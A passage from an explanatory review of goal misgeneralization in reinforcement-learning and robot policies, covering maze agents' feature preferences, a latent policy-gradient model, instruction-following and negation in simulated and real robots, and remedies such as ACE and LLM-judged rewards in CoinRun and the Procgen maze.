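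Early preferences also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that occurred only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them. The second stage doesn't discourage the old preference, because its maze contains no blue objects or diamonds to distract the agent. A preference for moving right survives CoinRun's training levels for the same reason. Agents whose goals had covered more features also pursued more of the test objects.

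A feature that an agent already valued could keep it from learning to value a new one. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less than the agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red had grown. Going to red objects already took it to the new goal, so there was little pressure to learn about the shape. The training curves fit this explanation. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed and then recovered quickly, but it sometimes did not drop when the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

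Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. When the goals shared no features, reversing their order made little difference.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking." If an animal has learned that a light signals food, and the light and a tone are then presented together before the food, the animal learns little about the tone.

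Training order also affects how other networks represent features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of an input. Features a network learned earlier tended to account for more of the variation in its activations, even when it ended up equally accurate on all of them. In one experiment, the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation. This effect of order may partly explain why early preferences persist. It can't explain blocking, because these networks had to learn every feature to do their task, whereas a maze agent can reach a red cross without learning about crosses.

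### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young propose latent policy gradients, a method that replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. The list of these variables is called w.

A second list, φ, describes an object. It has an entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature that the object has and a 0 for the others. The object's value to the agent is

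V(φ) = φ · Sw.

Here S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table shared by all agents. It determines how fast training raises the value of each feature, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Since φ only picks out entries and adds them, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

Values turn into choices by the same rule as Elo scores, on a different scale. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is

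e^(V_a) / (e^(V_a) + e^(V_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Simulated training adjusts w to raise p, the probability that the agent reaches its goal when the goal is the only object. It maximizes p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term favours some randomness, which stops the goal's value from growing without limit, and τ sets how much. The direction and size of each adjustment come from the gradient,

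(1 − τV) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ,

in which V is the goal's current value and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The first factor reaches zero when V equals 1/τ, so training stops there. Until then, every adjustment points in the direction Sᵀφ, and w moves along a straight line.

All the settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a plane (strictly a hyperplane, since w has ten dimensions), and the line meets it at a right angle. Training therefore moves w to the nearest point on the plane, an operation called projection:

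w_new = w + [(1/τ − V) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

A second stage starts from that point and projects it onto the plane for the second goal.

Blocking follows from the term 1/τ − V. If the new goal already has a high value because it shares a feature with the old one, training can add little more, and the new feature gets only part of that. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning explains blocking in much the same way. In that model, an animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and its expectation is the sum of the expectations it has learned for each signal present.

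When a distractor is present, the gradient has an extra term that pushes w away from the distractor's features. Training can then lower a value directly, whereas with the goal alone it can lower a value only if S links one feature negatively to another.

### A worked example

Suppose S is diagonal, with entries of 1 for colours and 2 for shapes. Let w start at zero and τ be 0.25, so training brings the goal's value to 4.

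For a red cross, Sᵀφ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The starting value is 0, so the multiplier in the projection formula is 4/5 = 0.8, and w becomes 0.8 for red and 1.6 for cross. Applying S again gives values of 0.8 for red and 3.2 for cross. The cross gets four times the value of red, although its entry in S is only twice as large, because S scales both the change in w and the value computed from w.

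A blue cross is now worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8. When the agent reaches one of the two, it chooses the blue cross with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.4)), or about 92 per cent.

Next, the agent trains on a blue cross. This goal is already worth 3.2, so training can add only 0.8, and the multiplier is 0.8/5 = 0.16. Blue gains 0.16 and cross gains 0.64.

| Value of | After red cross | After red cross, then blue cross | After blue cross only |
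|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Cross | 3.20 | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| A red cross | 4.00 | 4.64 | 3.20 |
| A blue cross | 3.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

For the two-stage agent, blue is worth 0.16 and red is still worth 0.8. Blue is worth 0.8 to an agent that trained only on the blue cross. Given a choice between the two crosses, the two-stage agent would take the red one, its old goal, about 65 per cent of the time, while the agent that trained only on the blue cross would take the blue one about 69 per cent of the time. Their training scores would not reveal this difference, because the two agents are equally likely to reach a blue cross when it is the only object in the maze.

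### How well the predictions do

Brown and Young fitted the entries of S, τ and a common starting value for w to the agents' test choices, using one set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value rises to at most about 1.43, well below the 4 in the example. The fitted S is not diagonal, and some of the links between features are strong. Training on a diamond raises the value of circles, a shape that no agent had trained on, and training on a cross lowers the value of rings.

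The researchers measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. They compared the full model with simpler versions, first by fitting and testing on all the agents, then by fitting on one-stage agents and testing on two-stage ones.

| Version | All agents | One-stage to two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
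| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No links between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal odds | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column is the harder test, because the model has to predict the result of a kind of training that was not in its data. Compared with assuming equal odds, the model reduces the error by about half, whereas a model that uses only the last goal reduces it by 30 per cent. This is good evidence that the first stage of training has a lasting, predictable effect. A model fitted on agents without distractors also predicted the preferences of agents with distractors well, with an error of 0.154.

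When the model is fitted on all the agents, it predicts their preferences almost as well if it ignores the order of the goals. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not capture the effect fully. One reason order accounts for so little is probably that blocking could make it matter for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. Of the other 56, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 trained on the same object twice.

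The gap is wider in the second column, which is also the cleaner comparison. One-stage training has no order, so both versions start from the same fitted numbers and differ only in how they treat the second stage. When they are fitted on all the agents, the version without order can probably partly compensate by adjusting S.

Any model that adds up feature values has an error of at least 0.125 on the full set, even if the values are fitted separately to each agent's choices. The full model closes 89 per cent of the gap between the error from equal odds and that minimum, using only the list of training goals. In pairs with a clear favourite, it predicted the favourite correctly 87.7 per cent of the time. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.0 per cent, probably because this adds pairs that the agent mostly ignored.

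Before making these predictions, a researcher has to train many similar agents and test their choices, because nobody can work out S from the design of the network. The fitted model also has no entry for a feature outside its list, such as yellow.

### Why shape outweighs colour here

Langosco and colleagues' maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looked like a preference for colour. Brown and Young found that shape usually has more influence than colour, and attribute this to a bias of convolutional networks. They cite Ritter and colleagues' study of ImageNet networks and Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018).

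In Feinman and Lake's experiments, whether networks came to prefer shape or colour depended on how the training objects were named. When the names depended only on shape, six examples in each of eight categories were enough for a convolutional network to match new objects mainly by shape. When the names depended on colour, networks developed a preference for colour, and needed less data to do so. Before any training, the convolutional network matched objects by colour 42 per cent of the time, by shape 38 per cent and by texture 20 per cent.

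A reinforcement learning experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues rewarded an agent for walking up to the object that a word named. Some words were ambiguous between colour and shape, such as "dax", which always went with a black pencil. When tested on "dax", the agent had to choose between a pencil of another colour and another black object. After training with eight shape words and eight colour words, it tended to choose by colour. It showed a notable preference for shape only after training with 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues conclude that the shape preference of ImageNet networks probably comes from the training data rather than the convolutional design.

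When the training data favour neither feature, convolutional networks have tended to use colour. Scimeca and colleagues found this with simple drawn objects. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found it too in *What shapes feature representations?*, where they trained two standard image networks on pictures whose colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture predicted the label, the networks favoured shape. Even before training, a linear classifier could read colour from the networks' activations most easily, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a network tends to build on whichever feature is easiest to read from its activations before training.

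The particular objects and how the game draws them therefore probably explain the maze agents' preferences. The fitted S gives each feature a strength, its entry on the diagonal of SSᵀ, which measures how strongly training on the feature raises its own value.

| Feature of training goals | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
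| Black | 1.6 |

Red and blue are both stronger features than diamond, so a study that trained agents only on red and blue diamonds would probably have reported that colour outweighs shape. The earlier maze experiments used few shapes, mainly a line and a gem, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* traced most of the apparent preference for colour to the colour channel that each agent happened to rely on. The two results are about different objects, and neither establishes a general rule.

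The maze's colours may also matter. The floor must be lighter than the black objects for them to be visible. If the floor is white, a red object is invisible in the red channel and dark in the green and blue channels, where the walls are also dark. Within a single channel, only shape would then distinguish the goal from a piece of wall, and in the green channel a blue cross would look exactly like a red one. Both facts would push a network towards shape. However, the networks can't be relying on one channel alone, because training on red slightly lowers the value of blue in the fitted model. Training the same agents on a differently coloured floor would test this explanation.

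Hermann and Lampinen's work suggests another test. If an agent's goal usually attaches to the feature that is easiest to read at the start, a linear classifier should detect crosses more easily than red in an untrained maze network, and red more easily than diamonds. If it does, researchers could estimate part of S before training any agents.

### One network design, one game, one seed

All the agents used the same network design, algorithm and kind of maze, and none trained in more than two stages. Brown and Young expect the ranking of features to depend on the network, but think the method could work for other networks. They also suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of both strong features and early preferences.

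The researchers trained only one agent, with one seed, on each list of goals. They argue that having many similar lists, such as one with a red ring and another with a blue ring, partly makes up for this. That argument is reasonable for averages, but not for individual cases such as the agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross. The model also makes the same prediction for every seed, although changing the seed alone can change an agent's preferences. Some of the model's remaining error may therefore be variation that no list of goals could predict. Measuring how much would require training several agents on each list, with different seeds.

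Brown and Young hope to eventually predict how the successive stages of a language model's training shape its values. A later post, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, uses simpler equations to show that when two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely can receive larger updates and pull further ahead. The post adds that this does not prove the same thing happens in language models.

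## Agents that are told their goal in words

A maze agent trained to reach a red cross gets no description of its goal, and "red things", "crosses" and "red crosses" all fit its reward equally well. If each episode instead comes with an instruction, such as "find a red ball" or "find a blue ball", the reward depends on the words, and the agent must behave differently in the same room when the instruction changes. An agent that always heads for one colour or one corner loses reward during training.

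To an untrained network, words are arbitrary symbols, so the agent has to learn from the reward how to respond to them. It could learn which feature or action goes with each word, or it could learn each instruction as a whole, so that "lift a pencil" and "lift a mug" have no more in common than two unrelated commands. Both earn full reward on the training instructions, so researchers distinguish them by testing agents on new combinations of familiar words. Handling these correctly is called systematic generalization. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that people do this readily, since anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

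### Lifting and putting

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested agents in a simulated 3D room. Each agent saw the room from its own position and had 26 actions for moving, looking, and gripping and turning objects. Its network had convolutional layers for the picture, a part that read the instruction word by word, and a memory that fed an actor and a critic. No part of the network was designed specifically for grammar or symbols, and the agents learned from reward alone.

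In each episode of the lifting experiment, the room contained two objects. To "find" an object, the agent had to come within two metres and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To "lift" it, the agent had to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. Choosing the wrong object ended the episode without reward. During training, the agent had to find all 43 objects but lift only 31 of them, mostly household items such as mugs and pencils. The other 12 included a bus, a rocket and a vase. When first told to lift one of these 12, the agent did so with near-perfect accuracy.

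In one variant, the agent lifted every object during training, but the "lift" instructions identified objects only by colour, as in "lift a green object". The objects' names appeared only in "find" instructions. When the agent was then told to lift an object by name, it succeeded almost every time.

Putting an object somewhere takes more steps than lifting it. The room now also contained a bed and a tray, and the agent had to place the correct one of three small objects on the bed or the tray, depending on the instruction. It learned to lift all the small objects but to put only about 20 of them on the bed or tray. It then correctly placed the ten objects withheld from the putting training more than 90 per cent of the time.

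These results show that the agent learned "lift" and "put" separately from the objects they were paired with. They show less about motor skill, because lifting in this simulation takes the same movements whatever the object's shape. Shape matters somewhat more in putting, where the agent can knock the object against the head of the bed.

### "Not a box"

Negation was much harder. Hill and colleagues gave the agent instructions such as "find a box" and "find not a box". The room again contained two objects. For the second instruction, one was always a box, and the agent had to go to the other. The agent learned to find every object but practised negation with only some of them. The researchers then tested negation with eight objects withheld from that practice, such as a teddy and a rubber duck.

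| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with withheld objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so after training with six objects, the agent was more likely to go to the object it should have avoided, even though it made no mistakes on its training instructions. An agent that ignored "not" would score close to zero, so the word had some effect.

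Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned "not a book" as a list of the other objects it had practised negation with. Such a list works in training but doesn't help with "not a teddy". The agent had also often earned reward for going to the teddy when the instruction named it, which may explain why it did worse than guessing.

The list and the general rule "go to the other object" earn the same training reward, much as going to the coin and going to the wall do in CoinRun. Adding more objects helped here, although adding more training levels of the same kind doesn't help in CoinRun. A long enough list would still fit the training with 100 objects, but the list grows with every object while the rule stays the same, so the rule probably becomes easier to learn by comparison. The largest set also contained different kinds of objects, including a lot of furniture and appliances, so the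 improvement may not be due to number alone.

### The same task in a different world

To find out what else helps, Hill and colleagues built a flat version of the putting task on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moved up, down, left or right, picked up an object by stepping onto it, and carried it to the bed. They reduced both versions to ten objects. The agent practised lifting all ten but putting only three, and was tested on putting the other seven. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across five agents with different initial weights.

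| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with withheld objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole room in a fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

Even in the 3D room, accuracy was far below the 90 per cent reached in the earlier experiment, where agents had practised the putting task with about 20 objects. The type of world also affected accuracy. Centring the view on the agent closed most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room, although it made the training task harder to learn.

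The benefit of the centred view seems to come from the agent always being in the same place in the picture. With a fixed view, the network has to recognize the same situation at 81 different positions. The centred view also showed only 5 by 5 squares, so the agent might have generalized better because it had to remember what it couldn't see. But when Hill and colleagues made the centred view large enough to show the whole room, accuracy was 0.64. They also made the agent visible behind carried objects, which had covered it on the grid, in case it was losing track of itself, but this didn't help.

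A moving agent also sees each object from many angles. To test whether this matters, the researchers compared an agent with a classifier that had almost the same network. Both got instructions such as "find a red ball" and had two objects in front of them. The classifier saw only the first frame and answered "left" or "right", while the agent walked to an object. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent scored 1.00 and the classifier 0.80. The researchers liken the agent's experience to having extra training images. However, the classifier also reached only 0.95 on its training instructions, perhaps because it saw the objects from further away, and it learned from correct answers instead of reward. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of movement.

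Hill and colleagues tested whether language itself helps an agent divide the world into reusable parts. They used a grid with four objects of one colour and shape and four of another. In each episode, one type was correct. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each correct object it picked, and the episode ended if it picked a wrong one. Some agents were told the name of the correct type, while others had to pick an object and see whether it brought a reward. In episodes where the first pick was correct, both kinds of agent did well above chance on new combinations of colour and shape. The agents without language did slightly worse in training and testing, but the gap became negligible with more training.

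Language was therefore not necessary for handling new combinations, though the researchers call this analysis inconclusive. Agents without an instruction learned the goal from the first reward of each episode. The maze agents that chose between colour and shape could not do this, because their tests ended at the first object.

Hill and colleagues acknowledge that even their 3D room is far simpler and more regular than the real world. They don't have a theory of why the agents generalize, and they stress that the agents are far from fully systematic. Five agents per condition is also a small sample, so the 3D room's lead over the grid on a task with colours and shapes (0.97 against 0.91), for instance, could easily have been chance.

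### When an instruction has to separate colour from shape

That colour and shape task used ten colours and ten shapes. Agents trained on 96 of the 100 combinations and then had to find the other four, which were a red hat, a green hat, a red ice lolly and a green ice lolly. The wrong object in the room could share the target's colour or its shape, so the agent needed both words of the instruction.

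This removes the ambiguity found in the maze experiments without instructions, where an agent could earn full reward by using either colour or shape. Suppose the wrong object shares the target's colour in half of the episodes and its shape in the other half. An agent that uses only colour has to guess in the first half and is right in the second, so it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which leaves a large error for training to correct. The high scores on the four new combinations show that the agents learned to use both features.

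Naming the goal doesn't settle which feature the agent pursues if the name always goes with both features, as "dax" always went with a black pencil in the 2017 experiment. There the agent's choice between colour and shape depended on which other words it had learned. It favoured colour after learning equal numbers of colour and shape words, and Hill and colleagues suggest this is because the network gets colour directly from the pixels.

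Words can also influence which feature an agent's goal attaches to when the reward fits several features equally well. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), agents had to pick the odd one out of four objects. In training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained on reward alone tended to choose by colour. Other agents also had to predict a short text explaining what they saw or why a choice was right, and this text referred to only one feature. These agents chose by the feature in the text more than 85 per cent of the time, whether it was colour, shape or texture.

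The text never changed the reward, and the agents didn't receive the text during the test. Predicting the text probably made the network represent that feature more clearly, and the actor then relied on it. With three seeds per condition, the result is good evidence of a strong effect but not of how often exceptions occur.

### Robots that recognize the scene

Hill and colleagues' agents began without knowledge of words, but many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on images and text. Further training teaches the network to produce arm movements from camera images and an instruction. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward. The same ambiguity can still arise. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, a policy can copy the demonstrations by recognizing the scene and ignoring the words.

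Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on altered versions of these tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop among seven kinds of change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models, fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent.

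The policies may cope with rewording because they understand language well or because they ignore their instructions. To find out which, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked the policies to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry on with the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When the object was missing, the arm still grasped at the object's usual location.

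High scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence of understanding. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer policy succeeded on 83.9 per cent of LIBERO-Plus's reworded tasks, but cautions that this doesn't demonstrate understanding of all variations in language.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong, because rewording could not lower the success of a policy that ignored the words. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions and measured success on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. With instructions, all three policies in the table succeeded 85 to 99 per cent of the time.

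| Success without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

The Goal group is different because all ten of its tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction shows which one to do. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time, which is about what two of the policies scored. These policies do use the instruction where the demonstrations require it. Fei and colleagues had found that the Long group was the only one in which OpenVLA-OFT lost much of its success without instructions. Neither study explains the disagreement.

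Fang and colleagues also gave new instructions in familiar scenes. On average, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4 per cent of the time and the scene's usual task 78.6 per cent of the time. For π0.5, these figures were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent. The policies fail partly because they are drawn to the familiar object. In one group of tasks, removing that object without changing the instructions raised the three policies' average success from 20 to 40 per cent.

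The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm with three identical white cups. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one each with the left and right cups. The arm then touched the correct cup in only two of ten trials when told to take the left one, and three of ten when told to take the right one.

In other benchmarks, the scenes can make instructions almost unnecessary. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained with instructions succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time on 24 tasks for a humanoid robot, and one trained without them succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes this reliance on the scene as an obstacle to systematic generalization, since a policy may carry out a combination it has seen in similar surroundings instead of the new one in the instruction.

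### Imitation and reward

One of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested, RIPT-VLA, was also trained on reward. Its training starts from OpenVLA-OFT. The policy makes several attempts at each task and earns a reward only for success, and a version of PPO then makes the successful movements more likely. On reworded instructions, RIPT-VLA scored 80.1 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT.

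There is little reason to think the reward helped. In LIBERO's usual scenes, an attempt that ignores the instruction and does the familiar task generally earns full reward. RIPT-VLA's training also discards any situation in which all the attempts succeed or all fail, and its starting policy already succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Hill and colleagues' agents also trained on reward, but they learned to follow instructions, in a room where the words were the only guide to the goal. One policy can't show what reward does in general, but the contrast suggests that how instructions are paired with scenes in training matters more than whether the policy learns from reward or from demonstrations.

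Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this directly for imitation learning. They fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with one instruction and the other pairing viewpoint B with a second instruction. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the policy tended to carry out the first, and only 20 per cent of such attempts succeeded. Its "shortcut degree", a score for how far it followed the viewpoint, was 0.6.

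They then added demonstrations with a third object from both viewpoints. Each viewpoint now appeared with two tasks, so the viewpoint alone no longer determined the movement. The shortcut degree fell to 0, and success rose to 75 per cent.

Xing and colleagues measure how closely an instruction u and a viewpoint v go together by their normalized mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

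H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each one in bits, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If two equally large sets of demonstrations have no instruction or viewpoint in common, this becomes

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of the instructions and viewpoints within each set. With one instruction and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and Ī is 1, the maximum. With two equally likely instructions and two equally likely viewpoints per set, each of the four entropies is 1 bit, so C is 4 and Ī falls to 0.5.

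In both cases, though, I itself is 1 bit, because the viewpoint still identifies which set a demonstration belongs to. Variety within the sets makes the shortcut less informative relative to everything else that varies, but only overlap between the sets makes the viewpoint less predictive of the instruction. Variety can even do harm, as when Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulation from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, and success on new pairings dropped to zero.

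Large robot datasets often resemble these separate sets, because different laboratories collect demonstrations in their own surroundings. The instructions are also repetitive. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2 per cent of them linguistically unique. Xing and colleagues haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from such large collections, and they describe their experiments on real robots as limited in scale.

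### The object or its usual place

A policy may respond to its instruction without having connected the words to the right feature. "Pick up the butter" could send the arm to the butter or to the place where the butter was in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these two behaviors in six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed.

The researchers first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five policies went almost exclusively to the old position, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This test doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old position, so they then left the scene unchanged and asked for another object in it, which had been in a different place in its own training scenes.

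OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the scene's usual target, as if the instruction hadn't changed. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training. The words determined where these policies went, but only by selecting a remembered position. The maze agent trained with cheese in the corner could also have learned to go to either an object or a place. Here, the policy could learn either one as the meaning of a noun.

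Zhang and colleagues then tested how the instruction influences movement inside π0.5. The network uses attention to pass information between parts of its input, so the instruction can affect movement directly or through the parts of the image that show the named object. The researchers blocked each route in 200 episodes with moved objects. Under a stricter count, the unaltered policy made 29 successful reaches. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

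The network therefore locates the moved object and uses its location, but the direct route usually overrides this and sends the arm to the old place. When the objects hadn't moved, 199 out of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in the training scenes, so the conflict doesn't show up during training. Strengthening the route that uses the object's location and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent on a larger set of tests.

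In π0, neither block produced any reaches to moved objects. When the object moved, attention from its name followed it in π0.5 but not in π0. Both policies derive from the same vision-language model and trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but the difference between them existed before that training. A pretrained policy's earlier training can therefore affect what it learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

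An instruction may also do little more than select a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as corrections to a movement. Several policies were consistently weak at following the second kind, including some designed to follow instructions better. The study suggests that language may mainly identify the task, because training doesn't teach the policy how words should change the way it performs the task.

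### Telling a robot what not to do

Pretraining on text hasn't removed the difficulty with negation either. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion. The VLAs learned by imitation, first from demonstrations with ordinary instructions only, then from demonstrations with both ordinary instructions and ones containing exclusions.

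| Policy | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions | Negated, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 68.85% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 71.25% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.60% |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 229 of 250 trials with ordinary instructions and 31 of 250 with negated ones. The arm could perform the movements, so the failures came mostly from how the policy handled the negation. When a separate vision-language model first rewrote the negated instructions as ordinary ones, π0.5's success rate in simulation rose from 2.60 to 55.70 per cent.

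Li and colleagues also trained small added layers to make the network treat a negated instruction like an ordinary one that satisfies it. π0.5 then succeeded on 88.45 per cent of negated instructions without any new demonstrations, and in 222 of 250 trials with the real arm. But the method adapts a policy to a given set of negated instructions, so these scores don't show that the policy has learned a general meaning of "except". Testing that would require withholding some objects from the negated instructions in training and then asking the robot to avoid them, as Hill and colleagues did in their test of "not".

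## Changing the training so that the agent learns the intended goal

Standard CoinRun levels don't show whether the goal is the coin or the wall, so training an agent to pursue the coin reliably requires supplying more information or changing the bias of the network or the algorithm. Methods differ in what they add or change, so their scores mean little unless we know what each agent was given.

### Asking a person to choose between two goals

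Armstrong and colleagues, working with the company Aligned AI, began with the same CoinRun training that Langosco and colleagues had used. They tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved, and compared it with a scripted baseline that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the baseline in 55.50 per cent. With so many test levels, chance in the testing can't explain the gap, but the gap doesn't show that the agent was seeking coins. The agent avoided monsters better than the baseline, so it probably survived long enough to run into more coins.

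Their remedy, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), works in four steps:

1. During ordinary training, record which situations brought a reward and which did not.
2. Explore 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each. The agent gets no reward information here.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones and produce two reward functions that both fit the original rewards. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, the other reaching the coin.
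4. Show a person one high-scoring image for each function, ask which is correct, and train the agent for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels using the chosen function as its reward.

ACE is proprietary, and the study doesn't explain how it finds the two functions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a related method for classifiers. The method trains one network with several outputs to give the right labels on the training data, but makes the outputs differ from one another on unlabelled data from the new setting. A few extra labels then show which output to keep. In CoinRun, the useful unlabelled images would show a coin in the middle of a level or an end wall without a coin, because two reward functions that agree on every training level can disagree about those images.

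Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent, which skipped the question and maximized the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Information beyond ordinary training | Coin collected |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | None | 55.50% |
| Standard | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | Moved-coin levels without reward | 65.42% |
| ACE | The same, and one answer from a person | 71.70% |

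In one level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jumped over the coin, but only the ACE agent went back for it. Going back is better evidence that the agent seeks the coin than its score is, because an agent that only moved right would never turn round.

The study's title claims to solve goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is too strong, because the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The study gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on moved-coin levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses come from the wrong goal rather than the difficulty of the levels. It also does not report how much results varied between training runs.

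The person's answer supplies only one bit of information, but the agent also had help from the choice of levels. The unlabelled levels differed from the training levels only in the coin's position, which was the feature that mattered. If the background and the monsters had changed too, the two reward functions could have disagreed about the monsters while neither separated the coin from the wall. The agent also practised on levels of the kind used in the test. The prudent agent didn't need the person's answer because it pursued both goals, which works only when pursuing one doesn't prevent it from pursuing the other.

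Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many unlabelled levels. The company wanted the system to work out the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. Without a person to ask, the system would need some other basis for preferring the coin.

### A language model as the judge

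*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) replaced the person with GPT-4 Turbo. Nait El Barj and Sautory trained agents in the Procgen maze, with the cheese in a top-right region of varying size. After 50 million steps they paused training, gave the language model text versions of the agent's runs, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80 per cent of queries, the response identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

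They then let the agent play in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. GPT-4 chose the second run in a pair slightly more often, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts which run GPT-4 would prefer. For its last 25 million steps, the agent trained in the original mazes with the reward model in place of the game's reward.

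The agent then did better than a normally trained agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere for seven of the ten region sizes, and about as well for the other three. The improvement was largest for size 4, and there was none for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

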